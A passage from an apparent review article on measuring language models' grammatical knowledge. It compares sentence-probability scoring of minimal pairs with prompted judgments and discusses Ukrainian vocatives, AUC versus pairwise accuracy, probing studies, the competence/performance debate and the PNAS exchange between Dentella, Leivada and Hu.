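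This gap is modest compared with Hu and Levy's results, but it comes from one question format, with no solved examples and no reasoning before the answer. Babarytskyi and colleagues also compressed most of the models above 3 billion parameters to fit their hardware and did not measure how this affected the probabilities, so small differences between models could come from the compression.

### When both methods fail

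The Ukrainian test includes a case where asking a question doesn't rescue a low probability score. Standard Ukrainian requires a special form of a name, the vocative, when addressing someone. A speaker calling in a man named Oleh should say *Olezhe*. The models usually gave a higher probability to the sentence with the plain name *Oleh*. The table gives average accuracy for all 19 models on four of the six types of pair:

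| Type of pair | Total log-probability | Log-probability per token | Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement (control) | 0.951 | 0.886 | 0.838 |
| Case required by a verb | 0.768 | 0.664 | 0.648 |
| Expressions copied from Russian | 0.773 | 0.649 | 0.681 |
| Vocative | 0.153 | 0.323 | 0.325 |

The models' accuracy on vocatives is 0.153, so they consistently prefer the wrong form. Vocative forms are on average about half a token longer than the plain names, which puts them at a disadvantage when sentences are scored by total log-probability. Dividing by the number of tokens raises accuracy on vocatives to 0.323, still well below 0.5, but lowers it on the other three types.

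Length explains much more of the result for some models than for others. Lapa's 12-billion-parameter base model scored 0.560 on the vocative by total log-probability and 0.950 by log-probability per token. The 16 models without extra Ukrainian training averaged 0.079 by total and 0.227 per token. Most of these models still favour the plain name after adjusting for length, while Lapa's lower score by total log-probability is mainly due to the extra token.

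Comparing Lapa with the Gemma model it came from gives the clearest evidence about training. Training on additional Ukrainian text raised accuracy by total log-probability on the vocative from 0.267 to 0.560 and left it at 1.000 on the agreement control. It also raised the score on expressions copied from Russian from 0.853 to 0.951. MamayLM showed a similar pattern, but its developers also merged several models, so the improvement may not come from the Ukrainian text alone.

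The extra training did not fix every error. Ukrainian usage guides reject the phrase *pidniaty pytannia* ("to raise a question") in favour of *porushyty pytannia*, but journalists use the rejected phrase all the time. The correct phrase won only 16% of comparisons in the multilingual models and 25% in the Ukrainian-trained ones. Models trained on more text learn the expressions people use, including those that usage guides reject.

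### Where the advantage lies

The experiments support probability scoring for small models, especially small base models, which often can't answer the question even when they assign the right sentence a higher probability. Prompted scores catch up as models grow, and for some large post-trained models they are higher, either because the model answers well or because post-training has lowered its sentence probabilities. The base models above 8 billion parameters in White and Arase's table also did better when prompted, so neither size nor post-training alone determines which method gives the higher score.

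Leading commercial models are large and post-trained, and prompting has done best with models of that kind. Outsiders can't get the log-probabilities these models assign to sentences, but they can test the models' answers. Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, prompted Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna to choose between the two sentences in each of 348 BLiMP pairs. About 20 people had judged each pair, and a majority supported the benchmark's answer on 329 of them. On those 329 pairs, Gemini disagreed with the benchmark on 2, and the other two models on 9 each.

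Tang and Qu also asked the same models to rate each sentence separately from 1 to 5, and counted a pair as a failure unless the acceptable sentence got the higher rating. Gemini failed 23 of the 329 pairs, Claude 51 and GPT-6 Luna 55. Even these models look noticeably worse when they judge sentences one at a time, partly because equal ratings count as failures.

Tang and Qu then scored ten open-weight models of 1.5 billion to 9 billion parameters by sentence probability, on the English pairs and on 1,693 pairs in Quebec French. Among the pairs that people supported, the open models were 18.9 percentage points less accurate on pairs that Gemini's ratings failed than on pairs they passed. The open models also did worse on the pairs that a single human judge got "wrong", but only by 13.7 points. One model's prompted answers can therefore partly predict where the sentence probabilities of quite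 different models will fail. This fits Song and colleagues' finding that answers track what models have in common, but it gives no evidence that a model's answers reveal its own probabilities.

No model in these comparisons reasoned before answering. Chen and Jumelet switched reasoning off in models that offered it, and the other experiments used immediate answers. Reasoning could raise the prompted score further.

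## What must hold for the higher-probability sentence to be the better one

Probability and grammaticality are different properties, so a language model can give an ungrammatical sentence a higher probability than a grammatical one. Chomsky's 1957 example "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical, although hardly anyone would have had reason to say it. In lecture slides by Futrell (2026), GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical "Snails died the old" a probability of about 2^−49, which is about 64 times the probability of the grammatical "The ancient crustaceans expired" (about 2^−55). GPT-2 does better when both strings contain the same words. It gives "Flavorless sour thoughts dream angrily" about eight times the probability of the same words in reverse.

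Probability scoring treats the more probable of two sentences as the better one, whether "better" means more grammatical, more plausible or true. That inference needs five premises:

1. The model has learned roughly how probable different texts are.
2. The property under test makes a sentence more probable, other things being equal.
3. The two candidates are alike in everything else that affects probability.
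4. Any correction for length or word frequency leaves the comparison fair.
5. The conclusion concerns the same distribution that the tester scored.

### How well models learn the distribution

Nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence, so nobody can check a model's estimates against it. In *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022) avoided this problem by making an artificial language with known probabilities. They trained a medium-sized GPT-2 on 1.5 million sentences from the web and treated its output as the language. Then they trained new models on a million sentences sampled from it, and compared the new models' probabilities with the true ones on another 500,000.

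The new models underestimated the probability of well-formed sentences, especially the rarer ones, and tended to overestimate the probability of corrupted sentences. More training data reduced the underestimation but did not remove it.

Both errors reduce the good sentence's lead over the bad one, though the ranking stays correct unless they erase that lead. Suppose a good sentence is really 20 times as probable as a bad one. A model that underestimates the good one by a factor of 4 and overestimates the bad one by a factor of 5 will give them equal probabilities. The experiment used models of GPT-2's generation and far less text than developers use now, so it doesn't show how large these errors are in current models.

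Language models' learning is still incomplete for rare words. White and Arase found that replacing common words with very rare ones reduced accuracy only slightly on average. Median accuracy rose by 0.4 points for morphology, which includes agreement, but fell by 2.7 points for syntax and 2.8 for semantics. The largest losses came where the right choice depends on knowing a particular word, as in "These enterprisers were lugged by the gasman" and "These enterprisers were lolled by the gasman". Matching the two verbs for rarity makes the comparison fair, but a model can still rank the sentences correctly only if it has learned that *lug* takes an object and *loll* does not, and its training data may contain few examples of either verb.

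### Messages and errors

Hu and colleagues give a formal account of when grammaticality should raise probability. They imagine that a writer starts with a message, m. Usually the writer puts it into words according to the grammar (g = 1), and occasionally the writer makes an error (g = 0). The probability of a string s adds up all the ways in which somebody could have come to write it:

The probability of a sentence s is P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m), where the sum runs over every message m and both values of g.

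They assume that each message has exactly one grammatical wording, and that errors are rare and roughly equally common whatever the message. Let ε be the probability of an error and K the number of different errors a writer could make. A grammatical sentence then has about the same probability as its message. An ungrammatical string that is one error away from a grammatical sentence has about ε/K times the probability of that sentence's message. Dividing one by the other gives:

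P(good) / P(bad) ≈ (K / ε) × P(good sentence's message) / P(bad sentence's message)

The factor K/ε is how many times more probable a sentence is for being grammatical. With invented values of 0.01 for ε and 10 for K, the factor is 1,000, so the good sentence is 1,000 times as probable as a bad one with the same message. If their messages differ, the bad sentence is more probable when its message is more than 1,000 times as probable as the good sentence's message.

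Hu and colleagues illustrate this with GPT-2, which gives the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than the grammatical "The moons emerge". People write about one moon far more often than about several, and "The moon emerge" is one error away from "The moons emerge"'s singular counterpart, "The moon emerges". Suppose the message about one moon is 2,000 times as probable as the message about several, and the error makes a sentence 1,000 times less probable. Then "The moon emerge" is twice as probable as "The moons emerge". A model could have learned the agreement rule perfectly and still give the ungrammatical sentence the higher probability.

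These two strings differ by a single letter, but a pair that close can still be badly matched. In this example, Hu and colleagues count strings one edit apart as minimal pairs, which would include this one. But their formal definition also requires the bad string to be, most probably, a failed attempt to express the good sentence's message. "The moon emerge" is more probably a failed attempt at "The moon emerges", which would be a better match for it.

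The assumption that errors are equally common is a simplification. People make agreement errors more often when an attractor such as *cabinets* comes before the verb, so ε is higher there and the advantage of the grammatical sentence is smaller. This may partly explain why Futrell reports a ratio of only about 3.25 between "The keys to the cabinets are rusty" and "The key to the cabinets are rusty". If most writers use a form that grammar books reject, using the prescribed form lowers a sentence's probability, as seems to have happened with the Ukrainian vocative.

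### Pairs and pools

Hu and colleagues derived three predictions from this account and tested them on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. They used GPT-2 and Llama 3 70B for English, and two models trained on Chinese text.

If the two sentences in a pair share a message, their log-probabilities should be correlated across pairs. The correlation was strong in both languages, and generally weaker for pairs whose sentences were less similar in meaning, as measured with a separate model that represents sentences as lists of numbers.

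A speaker's rating of a sentence, like its log-probability, depends on how sensible the message is and how well the sentence expresses it. The two sentences in a pair share a message, so the difference in their ratings should correlate with the difference in their log-probabilities, and it did in both English and Chinese. In English, the correlation weakened as the two sentences became less similar, but the much smaller Chinese set of 213 pairs showed no clear trend.

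The remaining prediction is about pooling all the sentences instead of comparing them in pairs. The usual measure is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen grammatical sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means none.

Suppose there are two pairs with these invented log-probabilities:

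| Pair | Grammatical | Ungrammatical |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday message | −20 | −25 |
| Unusual message | −50 | −55 |

Within the pairs, accuracy is 100%. Pooling the pairs gives four comparisons between a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence, and the grammatical sentence has the higher log-probability in three of them. The exception is the comparison between the unusual grammatical sentence, at −50, and the everyday ungrammatical one, at −25. The AUC is therefore 0.75. Adding a third pair at −80 and −85 leaves the accuracy at 100% but lowers the AUC to 6/9, or 0.67. The more the messages vary in probability, the closer the AUC comes to 0.5.

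The real results are similar. The models ranked about 80% of pairs correctly, but the AUC for pooled sentences never exceeded 0.75, even with SLOR and the other corrections.

*Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) shows the same contrast. On a set of Dutch minimal pairs, Gemma 2 9B gave the grammatical sentence the higher mean log-probability per token in 86% of pairs, but the AUC of this measure on the same sentences was 0.63. On single Russian sentences the AUC was 0.47, slightly worse than chance. Under Hu and colleagues' account, the AUC can fall below 0.5 if the ungrammatical sentences in a collection happen to have more probable messages.

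In 2024 Leivada, Dentella and Günther argued that if probability reveals grammaticality, some threshold should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. They added that people can judge a sentence without seeing a matched alternative, so a model that needs the comparison differs from people. The point about people is fair, but no threshold on total probability could separate the two kinds of sentence. The probabilities of all complete texts sum to 1, so fewer than a million texts can have a probability above one in a million. English has no longest sentence, so infinitely many grammatical sentences are less probable than any given ungrammatical string.

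### Repairing a badly matched pair

Hu and colleagues give "Cordelia went to the store herself" and "He went to the store herself" as an example of a pair that no tester should use. Only the first is grammatical, but far more sentences begin with *He* than with *Cordelia*. The table gives invented probabilities for the subject and the final pronoun, with "went to the store" treated as equally probable after either subject.

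| Sentence | Subject | Pronoun | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cordelia … herself | 0.000001 | 0.002 | 2 × 10^−9 |
| He … herself | 0.01 | 0.00001 | 1 × 10^−7 |
| Cordelia … himself | 0.000001 | 0.00002 | 2 × 10^−11 |

The model gives *herself* 200 times as much probability after *Cordelia* as after *He*, as the rule requires. But the ungrammatical "He … herself" is still 50 times as probable overall as "Cordelia … herself", because *He* is a much more probable subject than *Cordelia*. A tester who looked only at the totals would wrongly conclude that the model hasn't learned the rule.

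Keeping the subject and changing the pronoun fixes the comparison. "Cordelia … herself" is 100 times as probable as "Cordelia … himself", and both are most naturally read as being about Cordelia going to the store. The rarity of her name lowers both probabilities by the same factor, so it doesn't affect their ratio.

The pronouns still differ in frequency. Suppose the model has a general preference for *himself* by a factor of 2. That preference halves the probability ratio in favour of the grammatical sentence here and doubles it in the mirror-image pair, "He went to the store himself" against "He went to the store herself". If the two ratios are 100 and 400, the log-probability margins are 4.6 and 6.0. Their average is 5.3, which corresponds to a ratio of 200. Averaging removes the preference for *himself*, just as averaging over the order of the options in a choice question removes a preference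 for one position.

### Corrections that add a bias

Pairs that match in length and vocabulary need no correction. When candidates differ, scores such as SLOR subtract a baseline, and Hu and colleagues analyse when such a subtraction should help. Their idea is that a good correction removes some of the variation that comes from the messages. Let X be the log-probability of a sentence and Y its baseline, such as its log-probability under a unigram model. Let σ stand for the standard deviation of each and ρ for the correlation between them. Then:

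variance of (X − Y) = σ_X² + σ_Y² − 2ρσ_Xσ_Y

Subtracting the baseline reduces the variance, σ_X², only if σ_Y is less than 2ρσ_X. The baseline must therefore follow the log-probability closely without varying too much itself. This analysis covers plain subtraction. Hu and colleagues found SLOR and the mean log-probability per token harder to analyse because both divide by length, although these two scores separated the sentences best.

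Correcting for word frequency can also reverse a ranking that was right. For example, a grammatical sentence of six common words might have a log-probability of −30, and an ungrammatical string of six rare words −48. If each common word has a log-frequency of −7 and each rare word −13, the baselines are −42 and −78. Subtracting them gives the grammatical sentence a score of 12 and the ungrammatical one 30. Dividing both scores by six, as SLOR does, would not change the order. The adjustment for rare words is larger than the difference in log-probability that had ranked the two correctly. This error would recur throughout a collection in which the ungrammatical sentences tend to have rarer words.

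### The case against reading grammar from probability

Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, make a stronger objection than the one about thresholds. They argue that nearly all the evidence for probability scoring comes from pairs in which one sentence is ungrammatical. Bad grammar is the only flaw in these sentences, so it is the only flaw a lower probability can coincide with. They compare this with judging the salt in a dish from the diner's face. If every dish is either well seasoned or too salty, a look of disgust identifies the salty ones, but in an ordinary restaurant the cause could also be too much oregano.

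They therefore compared several kinds of fault, using four variants of each of 50 ordinary sentences. They measured surprisal with eight open-weight models ranging from 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. One of the ordinary sentences was "John was craving a glass of cold water".

| Variant ending | Type | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| cold beer | Grammatical, less frequent | No significant difference from *cold water* in any model |
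| water cold | Ungrammatical | Higher than for *cold beer* in all eight models |
| cold tears | Pragmatically odd | Not significantly different from *water cold* in seven models, higher in one |
| cold laptops | Semantically odd | Higher than for *water cold* in all eight models |

The table shows one item of each type, but the results are averages over all 50. Leivada and colleagues reasoned that if surprisal indicates grammaticality, the ungrammatical sentences should have the highest surprisal. Instead, the semantically odd sentences had the highest surprisal in every model, 2.3 to 4.7 bits above the ungrammatical ones. Each additional bit means the probability is halved. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B was the only model in which the pragmatically odd sentences were also significantly more surprising than the ungrammatical ones. The values for all the types overlapped heavily, so no cut-off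 could have picked out the ungrammatical sentences.

This is good evidence that high surprisal doesn't identify bad grammar, but weaker evidence about how strongly models respond to bad grammar in general. Leivada and colleagues acknowledge that they used only one kind of violation per type, and that putting the adjective after the noun is normal in languages such as Spanish, which the models may also have learned.

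The variants also differ in their messages. "A glass of water cold" is a clumsy way to ask for cold water, which is an ordinary message. "A glass of cold laptops" is grammatical, but it expresses something almost nobody ever wants to say. Under Hu and colleagues' account, the first is less probable because of its error, and the second because of its unusual message. With the invented figures above, the error lowers the probability by a factor of 1,000, so any message less than a thousandth as probable as wanting cold water would be more surprising than the error. The account therefore gives no reason to expect ungrammatical sentences to have the highest surprisal.

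### Whether the two papers contradict each other

Leivada and colleagues don't contradict Hu and colleagues on their main points. Both deny that a sentence's low probability shows it is ungrammatical, and the account Hu and colleagues give explains why. Hu and colleagues claim that when a tester holds the message constant, the difference in probability between two sentences is evidence about the model.

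In a minimal-pair test, linguists have already decided which sentence is ungrammatical, and the question is whether the model's probabilities respond to the difference. Leivada and colleagues compare probability scoring to diagnosing post-traumatic stress disorder with a questionnaire about life satisfaction. Patients may well score lower than other people, but a low score has many possible causes. That comparison fits a grammar checker that flagged every improbable sentence in an essay, because the checker would be inferring from low probability alone that a sentence is ungrammatical.

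They still disagree about how to interpret such a response. Leivada and colleagues suggest that an ungrammatical string may get a low probability because it matches the training text poorly, without the model having learned any rule. The probability difference would look the same either way, so it can't show whether the model has learned a rule. Leivada and colleagues recommend other methods, including probing, which two groups have since used.

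A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's hidden states, the intermediate lists of numbers the model computes for each token. Wang, Qiu and colleagues trained one to tell ordinary sentences from copies with words inserted, deleted or shuffled. On three English test sets, it separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences better than log-probability did. It was worse at separating plausible from implausible sentences, so it had learned something closer to grammar alone. On the Dutch pairs, Gemma 2 9B's probe raised the pooled AUC from 0.63 to 0.73. Within pairs, probability was still slightly better, at 86% against 84%, as one would expect if matching the sentences had already removed most of the other differences that affect probability.

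Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, tested more directly whether such probes merely detect probability. They took their grammatical training examples from the least probable fifth of sentences and their ungrammatical ones from the most probable fifth, so a probe that relied on probability would have learned to give the wrong answers. Yet across 25 models, accuracy was never more than 3.2 points lower than with ordinary training. Probes trained on grammar were not fully specific to it, since they also succeeded in 11% of tests on properties such as plausibility and truth, compared with 56% of tests on grammar.

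These results count against the idea that models track only how familiar a string is. The probes show that the hidden states distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. But Katz notes that probes may find information the model doesn't use, so the results don't establish that this distinction makes the grammatical sentence more probable.

### Plausible events and things nobody writes down

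For grammar, we can reasonably assume that the better sentence is more probable, all else being equal, because most writers follow the rules most of the time. The assumption is less reliable for plausibility. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) gives the example of breathing, which people do constantly but rarely mention because it is obvious. Gordon and Van Durme named this gap between what happens and what people write "reporting bias" in 2013.

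*Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) notes that "yellow banana" is a less likely phrase than "green banana". Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, cite a finding that language models are biased towards describing bananas as green, presumably because writers mention a banana's colour mainly when it is unusual. A model may therefore rank "She ate a green banana" above "She ate a yellow banana", even though the sentences match in length and grammar and differ only in the colour under test. Closer matching won't help, but a tester might do better with a context in which people do mention the usual colour, such as a children's book about colours.

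Other errors arise when the two sentences are poorly matched. In *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025) compared sentences about impossible events with sentences about merely unlikely ones. "The car was given a parking ticket by the brake" is impossible, while "The car was given a parking ticket by the explorer" is only odd, but *brake*, unlike *explorer*, is strongly associated with cars. Under certain conditions, every model they tested, including versions of Llama 3 and Gemma 2, did worse than chance, meaning it gave the impossible sentence the higher probability more than half the time.

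Kauf and colleagues' pairs about the teacher and the laptop avoid this problem. Both sentences in a pair contain the same words, so the association between the words largely cancels and the difference in probability depends mainly on who did what. In the experiment by Leivada and colleagues, a high surprisal for *laptops* could reflect either implausibility or weak association, because laptops are both undrinkable and unrelated to glasses of cold drinks.

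### Common falsehoods and rare truths

Sentence probability is an even less reliable guide to truth. The familiar sentence "Goldfish have a memory of three seconds" is false. Changing "seconds" to "months" brings it much nearer the truth, but people rarely write that version. A model that had learned the distribution of text perfectly could still give the false sentence a higher probability, because people write it more often.

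Even so, models trained on contradictory text often favour the right answer, and *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) proposes a reason. Training a model to predict text is equivalent to training it to compress text. Correct answers to arithmetic problems all follow from the same rules, so a model that has learned the rules can predict them without memorizing each one, whereas it would have to memorize each random mistake. Training could therefore favour correct answers even when every problem appears once with the right answer and once with a wrong one.

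The same reasoning implies that this filter would not remove consistent errors. If a body of text applied the same wrong rule every time, the model could learn that rule as easily as the right one. Many popular falsehoods belong to systems with consistent rules. Astrology, for example, has rules about which signs go with which traits, and a model can predict astrological writing by learning them.

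Truth is also mixed up with other features of text. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) lists style, topic and frequency, and studies a toy world in which true statements tend to appear next to other true statements. A model in that world predicts the next statement better if it can detect whether the passage so far is truthful. A false sentence can then become more probable after other false sentences. Putting text before the candidates may therefore change which of them ranks higher, even if that text is unrelated to the question.

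### Texts, answers and events

The last premise is that the tester scored the right distribution. Wagner and Abend distinguish three that are easy to confuse, and illustrate them with a biased coin. Suppose that it lands heads 60% of the time:

| What the probability describes | Ideal probability of "heads" |
|---|---|
| How often texts about the coin say "heads" | Perhaps 70%, if writers favour the word |
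| The best single prediction of the next toss | 100%, because always guessing heads is right most often |
| How often the coin lands heads | 60% |

The 70% is invented, but models do have a bias towards "heads", according to the paper. Each figure is right for its own purpose. Pretraining teaches the model to match the distribution of texts, while post-training rewards good answers, which pushes the model towards the best single response. Neither directly trains the model to match how often the event happens, so a tester needs a separate reason to treat a token probability as the chance of an event.

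Wagner and Abend recommend asking the model to state the probability in its answer. They concede that stated probabilities are often inaccurate, but cite evidence that they are more accurate than estimates from token probabilities. They apply the same point to opinions. In a 2022 survey, about 10% of American adults said that the Earth is flat. A model that reproduced this distribution would say that the Earth is flat in about one answer in ten, although the survey figure does not indicate how likely the claim is to be true.

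The distribution of texts is usually the right one for grammar, since the question is how people write the language. The premise can still fail when a tester scores plain sentences with a post-trained model, which may be one reason Gemma 4 31B became much worse at ranking them after post-training.

Wagner and Abend also use the distinction to criticize Hu and Levy's view that a perfect model would give the same next-word probabilities with and without the question. They argue that completing a text and answering a question about it are different tasks. If *are* is the most common next word, with a probability of 0.2, a model should give it 0.2 when completing the text but nearly 1 when answering the question.

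They are right about the probabilities, and this could explain some of the weak correlation between Hu and Levy's two methods. But the objection doesn't explain lower accuracy on choices between two candidates. A model that gives *are* 0.2 and *is* 0.05 when completing the text should still favour *are* when asked, and by a wider margin, so picking *is* would be a wrong answer.

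## Which score shows what a model knows

A model may give *are* a higher probability than *is* after "The keys to the cabinet" and still pick the sentence with *is* when asked which sentence is better. It then passes one test of subject-verb agreement and fails the other, and researchers disagree about which result shows whether it has learned the rule. Much of the argument uses the linguist Noam Chomsky's 1965 distinction between people's knowledge of their language (competence) and their use of it (performance).

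### Competence and performance

Competence is a speaker's knowledge of a language, and performance is how the speaker uses it on a particular occasion. The standard example of the difference is centre embedding, which puts one clause in the middle of another. Most people can follow "The mouse the cat bit died" but lose track of "The mouse the cat the dog chased bit died". *Why Large Language Models Are Poor Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (Katzir, 2023) gives the usual explanation, which is that people know how the construction works but run short of working memory, and they often understand the sentence when given more time.

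A model can also perform well without being competent. In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2026) contrast a student who passes an exam by cheating with one who knows the material but fails from nerves. Since "knowledge" may be the wrong word for a machine, they define competence as a system's computational capacity to meet the standard of success under fair testing conditions. On that definition, the dispute is about which testing conditions are fair.

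Hu and Levy suggest that a model's string probabilities correspond to its competence and its answers to prompts correspond to its performance. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A model's probabilities for strings reflect the generalizations it learned from its training text.
2. A prompted answer depends on those generalizations and also on the ability to report what follows from them.
3. A wrong answer may therefore be a failure to report, so it doesn't prove that the model lacks the generalization.

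A tester can't conclude from a wrong generated answer that a model lacks the relevant knowledge, but a high probability score doesn't prove that the model has it.

### Whether a model can fail to use what it knows

Katzir denies that the distinction between competence and performance applies to language models, writing that "when they fail it is their competence that is at fault". Hu and Levy take him to mean that the architecture, the weights and the preceding text completely determine the next-word distribution, and that the model computes this distribution every time it runs. Tiredness and distraction cannot make a model's behaviour differ from its knowledge.

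To illustrate this, he asked GPT-3.5 what the mouse and the cat did in "The mouse that the cat that the dog painted taught sang". GPT-3.5 called the sentence nonsensical. When he told it to think a bit longer, it apologized and repeated its answer, which he takes as a sign that more time doesn't help it. But a model of this kind gets more computation by writing out intermediate steps, and GPT-3.5 wrote none in its second reply, so the exchange doesn't test whether more computation would have helped. Hu and Levy point out that models can correct such errors when the prompt includes worked examples or lets them reason in writing first.

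Millière and Rathkopf give a cleaner example, using an experimental model built by Geiping and colleagues that can refine its internal state for more or fewer rounds before producing output. In their test item, somebody puts glow sticks in jars and has to get larger jars because the ___ "were too big". After a few rounds, the model gave *jars* the higher log-likelihood, but after more rounds it favored *glow sticks*. The weights and the text were the same, so the early failure came from too little computation.

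One item is only an illustration, but it counts against both positions. It contradicts Katzir, because the model failed at something it had the capacity to do. It also undermines the idea that probabilities are competence, because the change was in a probability. A log-probability is the output of a particular run with a particular amount of computation, so in that sense it is performance too, though measuring it places fewer extra demands on the model than asking a question does.

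Katzir also objects that probability is the wrong measure because models can't separate what is likely from what is grammatical. He gave GPT-4 the opening "The little duck that met the horses with the blue spots yesterday" and asked whether *are* or *destroys* was the better next word. GPT-4 chose *are*, which is wrong because the subject, *duck*, is singular. But the two words were badly matched, since *are* is far more common than *destroys* and ducks are unlikely to destroy things. A choice between *is* and *are* would have tested agreement alone. The probing experiments described earlier are also evidence against his claim, because they found a distinction between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences that probability did not explain.

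### Giving people and models the same test

Some researchers accept that prompts add demands but propose a different remedy, which is to test humans and machines under the same conditions. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* summarizes a 2020 argument by Chaz Firestone, who warned that humans and machines may score differently because testers give them the task in different ways.

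Lakretz and colleagues found that people beat language models at agreement across nested clauses in centre-embedded sentences. But the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. As Millière and Rathkopf recount, Andrew Lampinen later put a few examples in the models' prompts, and the models then did as well as the people or better, even with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

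Examples can teach a skill as well as explain the task, and so can the training that the people received. The human and machine scores are therefore comparable, but they don't show what either group could do beforehand. Probability scoring makes it difficult to match conditions in this way, because nobody can read sentence probabilities from a person.

Another objection is that a model can have the information in its distribution without knowing the rule. Dentella and colleagues expect someone who has learned a rule to apply it wherever it holds and to recognize violations. For example, an English speaker says "I ate an apple" and notices that "I eated an apple" is wrong. By that standard, a model that correctly predicts *are* but accepts *is* when asked to judge the sentence has only part of a speaker's knowledge of the rule.

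One reply is that the question has to make sense to whoever answers it. If a speaker misunderstood it, linguists would not conclude that the speaker lacked the grammar. Dentella and colleagues note that people without schooling in their own language may find it hard to reflect on it, so linguists often ask them to judge by how they actually speak. This is a better reply than the usual one, that people can speak well without being able to state the rules, because judging a sentence requires much less than stating a rule. Few English speakers could explain why "a red big car" sounds odd, yet they notice it.

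### The exchange in PNAS

Both sides applied these arguments to the same data in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). Between November 2022 and February 2023, Dentella and colleagues had tested three OpenAI models: text-davinci-002 (davinci2 below), text-davinci-003 (davinci3) and ChatGPT. They prompted each model with "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?", followed by one of 80 sentences, and repeated this ten times for every sentence. The sentences covered eight phenomena, including agreement attraction, centre embedding and the order of adverbs, with five grammatical and five ungrammatical sentences for each.

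| Model | Correct | Answered yes | Good sentences accepted | Bad sentences rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| davinci2 | 59.0% | 60.0% | 69% | 49% |
| davinci3 | 55.6% | 89.1% | 95% | 17% |
| ChatGPT | 57.0% | 75% | 82% | 32% |

The last two columns can be calculated from the other figures because half the sentences were grammatical. No model beat chance on the ungrammatical sentences. Attraction, shown in the cabinet example, was the only phenomenon on which the models as a group rejected ungrammatical sentences more often than chance.

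Every model in the table accepted good sentences more often than bad ones. This suggests that the models are somewhat sensitive to the violations, though Dentella and colleagues conclude that they are not. A footnote in their paper gives an average d′ of 0.63. This statistic measures how well the answers separate good sentences from bad ones after allowing for a bias towards yes, and 0 means no separation. Under the usual assumptions, 0.63 corresponds to about 67% accuracy in choosing between two sentences, so the yes-bias hid some sensitivity, but not much.

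The answers were also unstable. When a model was given the same sentence again, its answer changed an estimated 22% of the time. The models ran on default settings, and random sampling could produce this much instability, since a model with a fixed 87% probability of one answer would switch 22% of the time. Dentella and colleagues also looked only at each model's more frequent answer to each sentence, which is roughly what a temperature of zero would give. The share of yes answers then rose from 74.7% to 85.0%, so removing the randomness would have fixed the instability but increased the bias toward yes.

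For comparison, 80 people judged the same sentences, ten for each phenomenon. They were about as accurate as the models on grammatical sentences and far more accurate on ungrammatical ones. Their answers also became steadier with repetition, while the models' did not. But *Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models* notes that humans also tend to say yes whatever the truth, and reports response biases in many of the 16 open-weight models tested.

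Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) replied in a letter, *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*. For each of the 80 sentences, they wrote a counterpart that differed only in the grammatical feature under test, then compared the total log-probabilities that davinci2 and davinci3 gave the two versions. The models scored at or near 100% on every phenomenon except centre embedding, where people had scored only 47.1%. The more surprising a sentence was to the models compared with its counterpart, the less often participants had called it grammatical, with correlations of −0.74 for davinci2 and −0.67 for davinci3.

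The letter also questions the answer key. Some participants consistently accepted *themselves* as a singular pronoun, and 43% accepted sentences such as "Gary still perhaps drives to work", which the key marks as wrong. Such disagreement looks more like variation among speakers than lapses of attention.

Finally, Hu and colleagues noticed that the people, unlike the models, had been told to press C for correct and N for not correct. They then gave four models the same wording. The yes-bias disappeared in all but davinci2, but davinci2 and davinci3 still scored near chance. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 outscored the people on the original answer key.

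The davinci3 result is the most informative in the exchange. With the new wording, the model no longer favoured yes, but its answers were still close to guesses. Its probabilities, however, ranked nearly all the non-embedded pairs correctly, so bias alone can't explain the gap between the two methods. The evidence about the newer models comes only from prompting because, as Hu and Levy had noted, OpenAI's interface did not provide token probabilities for its chat models. The case for GPT-4 therefore rests on the method that the letter criticizes.

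Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024) object in *Reply to Hu et al* that the letter holds models and people to different standards, because people judged single sentences while the models only had to rank the two sentences in a pair. They also object that fewer than half of the sentences in the new test came from the original one. Leivada and colleagues then searched the letter's data for the surprisal threshold that best separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. The best threshold classified 60% of sentences correctly for davinci2 and 58% for davinci3, almost the same as the original 59% and 56%.

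The complaint about standards is fair, but the similar percentages mean little because the two methods fail for different reasons. The prompted errors came largely from answering yes too often. A threshold on total surprisal fails because sentences differ in length, vocabulary and message, as the previous section explained. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) adds that even if grammaticality is all or nothing, the strength of a model's preference within a pair can reveal graded knowledge.

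Leivada and colleagues also object to comparing model probabilities with human judgments, since Hu and Levy had themselves shown that probabilities and judgments differ. The correlations are still valid, because one quantity can predict another of a different kind. But they show only that the models' probabilities predict which sentences people accept, not that the models judge sentences as people do.

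Their last complaint is about grading. When one model replied "I will be meeting with John and Karen C", Hu and colleagues counted the final letter as a correct answer, though a human participant would be unlikely to get credit for that reply.

### Later tests of the same claims

The group has since tested larger models. Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2025), in *Language in vivo vs. in silico*, conclude that size matters but that larger models still do not comprehend language as well as people do.

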